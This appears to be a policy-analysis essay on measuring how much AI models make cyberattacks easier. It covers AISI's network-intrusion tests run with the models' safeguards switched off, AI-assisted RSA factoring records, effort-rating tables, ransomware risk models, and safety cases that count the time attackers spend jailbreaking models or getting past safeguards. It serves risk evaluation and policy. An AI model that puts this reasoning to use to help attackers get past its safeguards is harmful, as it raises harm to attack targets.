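AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

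Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this one network. If the true success rate were below about 78 per cent, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² = 0.05). The result is weaker evidence about other networks because AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

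Each of these conditions affects the score. The first column of the table below counts only what a run used. The other two columns describe an outsider who must either get past a public model's safeguards or obtain a version without safeguards that the developer gives only to selected organisations. The ten days of jailbreaking and the moderate access are invented.

| Factor | As tested | With a jailbreak | With a restricted model |
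|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day: 0 | Ten days and a run: 2 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert in manipulating models: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Common Criteria total | 0 | 12 | 11 |

The outsider needs only one of the two, the jailbreak or the restricted model, so the outsider's rating is the lower of the two totals, 11. The network would fail every AVA_VAN level with a score of 0 but would meet the lowest two with 11. The model's ability is the same in all three columns, so which levels the network meets depends on conditions that the test did not examine.

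The price of a run hardly affects the rating. Only the smartcard method gives a price range for equipment, and it treats anything up to €10,000 as standard, so a run could cost fifty times as much without adding a point for specialised equipment. But the price does affect how often an attacker can try. At the median cost, attacking 200 similar networks would cost about $34,000.

Zero Energy also doesn't yield a difference score, because that needs a rating without any model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that GPT-6 Astra and its successor are better than an older model, but not how much effort they save. To learn that, AISI would need an estimate of how long a team of people would take to break into the same network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, without waiting for such an estimate,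 said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

### Factoring records and computing power

Two factoring records from September 2026 show AI agents doing a specialist's work on a task that still took a lot of equipment. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. In 1991, according to Scientific American, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for splitting them.

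The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with 260 digits, as Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), Lu worked with the coding agent Devin and Weis with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the calculations ran on otherwise idle machines.

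Adapting such software would normally take a programmer who knows both the mathematics and the hardware, so the agents took over much of the specialist work, but the calculation itself still had to be run. *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, which means that breaking it takes as much work as searching through 2⁷⁴ possible keys. The usual formula gives about 75 bits for an 896-bit number and 80 for a 1,024-bit one. Each additional bit of strength doubles the work, so a 1,024-bit key would need roughly 30 times as much computing as Weis's record. Weis therefore describes 1,024-bit keys as vulnerable to organisations that have fleets of GPUs in data centres.

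Of the five factors, expertise might fall from expert to proficient, a drop of 3 points, and the time spent writing software would also fall. Equipment would stay at specialised or bespoke. The 3-point drop is a guess, because Lu and Weis work for companies that build AI and nobody has tested whether a layman could direct the agents as well as they did.

The long gap before the two records is also weak evidence of difficulty. The prizes had ended years earlier, and the record may have stood partly because few people were trying to break it. Littlewood and colleagues raised the same problem about systems that go years without a breach.

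### Knowledge, access and physical equipment

Knowledge of the target has received little direct study. In one relevant test, ReproBAIT, coding agents try to rebuild biological AI tools whose developers published only part of the method. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that developers sometimes withhold details to prevent misuse, a protection that fails if an agent can work them out. An agent that succeeds would lower the required knowledge from restricted or sensitive to public, though it would need some time and computing. The test covers knowledge of a tool's design, and it is uncertain how far the result would apply to the layout of a particular factory or the procedures of its guards.

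Access and physical equipment are harder to test because researchers normally have to provide both before a trial can start. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory, and AISI supplied a foothold in a network. Once every participant has the same access and equipment, the trial can't show whether a model would have helped anyone get them.

To measure these factors, researchers would have to let participants try to enter guarded places or buy controlled goods. Most such attempts would be illegal or dangerous unless everyone involved consented, and guards and suppliers who had consented might behave differently. Results would also vary between sites. For example, a request written by a model might convince one supplier but fail with another that telephones every new customer.

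Active defenders complicate computer tests in a similar way. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests in which defenders can detect and answer an attack, but warn that these cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Tests without active defenders leave a serious gap in the evidence on window of opportunity, because an attack that takes five hours on an unwatched network may be impossible if somebody notices it after one.

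Automated laboratories may eventually reduce the manual skill that experiments require. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai whose AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and repaired some faults. Such a laboratory could lower the expertise a user needs but raise the equipment rating from standard to bespoke, unless its operator accepts orders from outsiders. The work on AutoDNA did not measure how much the laboratory would help a beginner.

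### How quickly the results go out of date

Trials with people are slow compared with model development. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. The newest models in RAND's cybersecurity trial dated from August 2025, but the report came out in late May 2026. If the length of attack that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, models could complete attacks about four times as long by the time the report came out.

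Researchers can keep part of a trial current without repeating all of it. The results for people without AI should stay valid for longer than the results for people with it. If the tasks are done on a computer, new models can attempt them, as RAND's agents did for less than $20. For laboratory work, researchers can check whether new models repeat the mistakes that held earlier participants back, but only another trial with people would show how many more people succeed.

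| Factor | Best evidence | State of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Completion times in both large trials; AISI's estimates of human time | Well measured for computer tasks, less well for laboratory work |
| Specialist expertise | Beginners with models against experts without them (Zhang and colleagues); RAND's agents given simple instructions | Partly measured, mostly on written questions and exercises without defenders |
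| Knowledge of the target | Attack paths that models found in Zero Energy; AISI's test of rebuilding partly published tools | Poorly measured |
| Window of opportunity | None, because the researchers supplied the access | Unmeasured |
| Equipment | Computing used for the RSA records; a description of AutoDNA | Partly measured for computing, unmeasured for physical equipment |

The evidence is best for time and expertise, which account for 27 of the 57 points on the Common Criteria scale. How much a rating depends on these two factors varies by attack. In case A, the attack with unrestricted access, all 12 points that the model took off the rating came from time and expertise, and an assessor could check both with a trial. In case B, the attack is rated as hard mainly because of the claim that an AI model does not help with difficult access or the need for a bespoke machine, and no trial has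 tested that claim.

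## Expert models that turn uplift into attacks and losses

An effort rating can show that an AI model has made an attack easier. A developer deciding whether to release the model also wants to know how many more attacks to expect and how much damage they would do. Expert risk models estimate this by multiplying four quantities:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

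Attack potential contains none of the four, although the effort an attack takes can affect the first three.

### From a scenario to a range of losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure using methods borrowed from nuclear power and other industries that calculate accident risk. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a research organisation.

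The analyst begins by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Cyberattacks alone give about 560 combinations. The analyst drops the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and keeps those that are common or that AI is likely to affect.

The analyst next breaks each scenario into the four quantities and divides the attack into stages that must all succeed. There need to be enough stages to show where an AI model helps, but if there are too many, each expert has to imagine one particular route into the target, and the estimates leave out the others.

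The analyst then sets a baseline by estimating every quantity for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The figures come from incident reports, surveys and police cases, and an expert reviews them. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

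For the fourth step, the analyst needs indicators, which are measurements of what an AI model can do. Trials with people would be the most informative, but they are expensive and their results go out of date quickly, so the team uses benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and ranks the tasks by difficulty.

Experts then link the indicators to the four quantities. The analyst names a benchmark task and asks the experts to estimate one of the quantities, assuming attackers have a model that can solve that task and every easier one. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually.

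The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of results, which shows, for example, the probability that expected annual losses exceed $1 billion.

### A ransomware gang in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It gives one baseline in full, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

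| Quantity | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Probability of success | 0.064 | Estimated separately for each stage |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Ransom $50,000 to $400,000; recovery $0.3 million to $1.5 million |

The expected annual harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million.

Murray and colleagues derive the number of gangs from a series of assumptions. About 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its developers, and they assume that 200 are gangs of this size. They estimate that 40 per cent of the gangs target companies like these, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those that do both get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten. With every other figure unchanged, one gang would cause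 about $10 million of harm a year and 40 gangs about $410 million.

The number of attempts depends directly on effort. Half of the attempts fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten, so the average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days.

With six members working on attacks, the gang could make about six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues halve this because people have to wait for one another, which gives about 150 attempts a year. A second estimate, from the number of known victims, gives 350, and a third, from the income a gang needs to stay together, gives 400. Murray and colleagues settle on 200, which is closest to the first estimate of 150, based on effort.

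The attack succeeds only if every stage does. Nine of the stages are uncertain, and a success rate of 74 per cent at each would produce the overall figure, since 0.74⁹ is about 0.07. If a model raised each rate to 80 per cent, the overall probability would be 0.13, about double. Modest help at every stage can therefore raise the overall probability substantially, even if no stage changes enough to move an attack to a different level on a rating scale.

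### Volume uplift and the nine results

Part of the increase in harm may come from more attacks rather than better ones. Murray and colleagues call this volume uplift:

V = (N′ × M′) / (N × M).

N is the number of attempts each actor makes per year in the baseline, and M is the number of actors. N′ and M′ are the same quantities when attackers have AI. If V is 2, the target population faces twice as many attempts. Efficacy uplift is a separate ratio, the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it.

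For the ransomware gangs, the most likely values with the best AI models of October 2025 are about 12 actors and 215 attempts each, so

V = (215 × 12) / (200 × 10) = 1.29.

If a model could solve nearly all the benchmark tasks, the most likely values would be about 18 actors and 250 attempts, and V would be about 2.2. These figures are rough because the published charts use averages over the whole simulation, which a few very high estimates can raise.

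Some errors cancel out in a ratio. If there are really 20 gangs instead of ten, and AI increases their number by the same proportion, V stays the same. But the ratio is undefined for an attack that nobody attempts today, because the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The difference score has a similar gap for attacks that are impossible without a model.

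Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI models of October 2025, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. The largest contributor to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. Harm appeared to fall in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. According to the rationales for these estimates, AI tools would cause friction and could mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall is an artefact of how the estimates were made.

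Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on smaller companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a defender of company networks. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

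In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the model multiplies these quantities, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a larger effect for a less capable AI model than for a more capable one. In the two scenarios where harm fell, they tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which removed the high values and lowered the average.

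The link between benchmark results and crime is also weak. OpenAI's o3 had solved five tasks on one benchmark: the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest. To convert this into a single level, Murray and colleagues added the ranks to get 113, then found that the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to nearly the same total (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). They therefore assumed that attackers had a model able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although o3 had solved only two of those.

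For the ransomware scenario with October 2025 AI models, the middle 90 per cent of simulated results runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. This range leaves out some of the uncertainty, since the simulation does not include defenders responding with better protection, and it probably understates rare disasters. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI models that AISI tested in 2026 are much more capable than those from October 2025, so the estimates for an AI model that solves nearly every task are probably more relevant now.

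### Time saved and time spent on safeguards

In the nine cyber models, attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who face safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices who have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

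The risk in any situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The curve p(t) gives the probability that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average probability of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the uplift, in expected harm per year.

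Littlewood and colleagues had already described half of this calculation. Their probability of withstanding an attack, R(e), is 1 − p(t) if effort means time. They left out how much effort attackers would spend. Clymer and colleagues add this as f(t) and a, and rely on experts to estimate both.

The developer measures the safeguards by paying a team of testers to try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and recording how long they take. The developer also adds an estimate of the time attackers would lose to account bans. The result is E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. If a novice can use Q answers a day, a project that needs r answers takes r/Q days with an unrestricted model and r/Q + E(r) days with a protected one. With the protected model, the novice reaches the same probability of success E(r) days later.

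In an invented example, 20 people a year each spend 12 weeks on an attack that would cause $10 million of damage. Without AI, each has a 2 per cent chance of success. With an unrestricted model, the chance is 10 per cent after 12 weeks, 5 per cent after eight and 1 per cent after three.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected annual harm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 2% | $4 million | |
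| Unrestricted model | 10% | $20 million | $16 million |
| Safeguards that cost four weeks | 5% | $10 million | $6 million |
| Safeguards that cost nine weeks | 1% if the attacker persists with the model | $2 million | −$2 million, in practice 0 |

In the last row, the safeguards add more time than the model saves, so the formula gives a negative uplift. The developer should treat zero as the minimum, as with the difference score, because an attacker can ignore the model.

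The developer repeats the tests after release, because outsiders may find weaknesses that the testers missed. If the estimated harm approaches a limit set in advance, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, harm took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, because the attacks were slow. A month would be too long for an attack that takes a few days.

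Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes that the number of attempts per year stays the same, so it leaves out anyone whom the AI model encourages to try for the first time, although volume uplift includes them. It also assumes that AI affects the risk only through the time an attack takes.

### The same gang under both methods

The two approaches can give very different results, as the ransomware gang example shows. In the next table, the levels for each factor and all the figures with AI are invented. The AI model halves the gang's working time and lets a proficient attacker do an expert's job.

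| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ten days: 2 | Five days: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge, access and equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Common Criteria total | 8 | 4 |
| Gangs | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 |
| Expected annual harm | $102 million | $307 million |

The difference score is 4, and the attack stays in the lowest band because it was already easy. Expected harm triples, even though the success rate and the damage per attack are unchanged.

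The increase depends on what the criminals do with the time they save. If the existing gangs prefer to work less, and no new ones form, the harm stays at $102 million while the effort rating falls by the same 4 points. Some experts in the human study thought attackers could automate much of the technical work and make many more attempts, while others doubted that gangs would risk the extra attention from the police.

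Safeguards complicate the comparison further. Suppose one member of the gang needs 30 days to get past them, after which the model works for every attack that year. A rating of one complete attack would count 35 days, which scores 7 for time. Adding 3 for expertise gives 10 points, more than the 8 without AI, so the difference score is zero. But the gang has to get past the safeguards only once. Halving the average of 4.25 person-days per attempt saves about 425 person-days over 200 attempts, so the model is still well worth using. The same safeguards could deter a novice who plans a single attack.

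### The case for each approach

Expected harm bears more directly than an effort rating on the decisions governments and developers have to make. They can weigh it against the benefits of releasing a model, compare it with other risks, or use it to judge whether a defence is worth its cost. A risk model's predictions can also be tested. If it predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, something in the model needs correcting. Murray and colleagues propose registering some predictions before trials begin and checking others against security companies' records. An effort rating doesn't predict losses, so a rise or fall in crime can't show whether it was right.

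An advantage of effort ratings is that nobody has to guess how many people want to commit a crime. The human experts' estimates of numbers varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Some expected new ransomware gangs to appear as the technical barrier fell, while others argued that the main barrier was trust, citing a ransomware developer who had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Researchers can't settle that disagreement in a laboratory, but they can test whether a proficient attacker can carry out a given attack in a week. The advantage is greatest for attacks that have never happened, because there is no record of past attempts on which to base an estimate.

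Ratings still don't measure intent, so a developer that sees a drop of 12 points has to judge whether anyone will take advantage of it.

### Feeding a factor rating into a risk model

The two methods can also be combined, with a laboratory or trial measuring the effort and experts estimating the behaviour. The model needs the level of each factor, not just the total.

| Factor | What it could inform in the risk model | What experts would still have to estimate |
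|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Attempts per actor; chance of success within the time attackers will spend | Whether attackers use saved time for more attacks |
| Expertise | Number of actors able to attack | How many of them want to |
| Knowledge of the target | Probability of success at stages that need inside information | How often such information leaks |
| Window of opportunity | Number of reachable targets; probability of getting access | How well sites are guarded |
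| Equipment | Number of actors able to attack | Who would pay for it or could obtain it |

Separate ratings for identification and exploitation would be especially useful here, because a single figure for elapsed time would not show which of the two AI has shortened. Suppose a gang has 1,500 person-days a year, spends 300 developing an attack and needs four to repeat it on each new victim. It can make (1,500 − 300) / 4 = 300 attempts. If AI halves the development time, the number rises to about 338, but if AI halves the time per victim instead, it rises to 600.

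Murray and colleagues estimated probabilities for the stages of an attack rather than the resources it requires, because time, money and knowledge are hard to convert into one another. The five-factor scale converts them by assigning points, with the problems already described. But Murray and colleagues concede that a model based on resources might give a simpler notion of uplift, and their own estimate of attempts per gang started from person-days.

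### Thresholds that nobody has defined

AI developers publish safety frameworks that say what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The assessment comes from SaferAI, which also promotes quantitative risk models, and its criteria favour explicit numbers. But many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so a reader can't tell when a model has crossed them.

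The same objection applies to a threshold of "material uplift" if the developer doesn't define the term. The phrase doesn't specify who receives the help, which tools they already had, or how large an improvement counts as material. This vagueness can have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

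A developer could replace "material" with a number of points, such as a difference score of at least 6. It would then have to name a task, an attacker and a baseline, which would be an improvement, but the score would be a poor measure of harm. The ransomware attack would not meet the threshold because it drops by only 4 points, although the harm could triple. Case B, the attack that needs difficult access and a bespoke machine, drops by exactly 6 points and would meet it, even though nearly everyone might still be unable to carry out the attack.

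A threshold written in terms of the factors would be clearer. For example, a developer could commit to stronger safeguards if a model lets proficient attackers complete a specified task within a week when it takes experts a month with existing tools. Testers could check that directly, at least for computer tasks. But this threshold would limit what the model can do, whereas a limit on risk also has to state how much harm is acceptable and how often. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. To find out whether the capability threshold keeps a model within a risk limit, the developer would need a risk model, including its estimates of how many people will attempt an attack.
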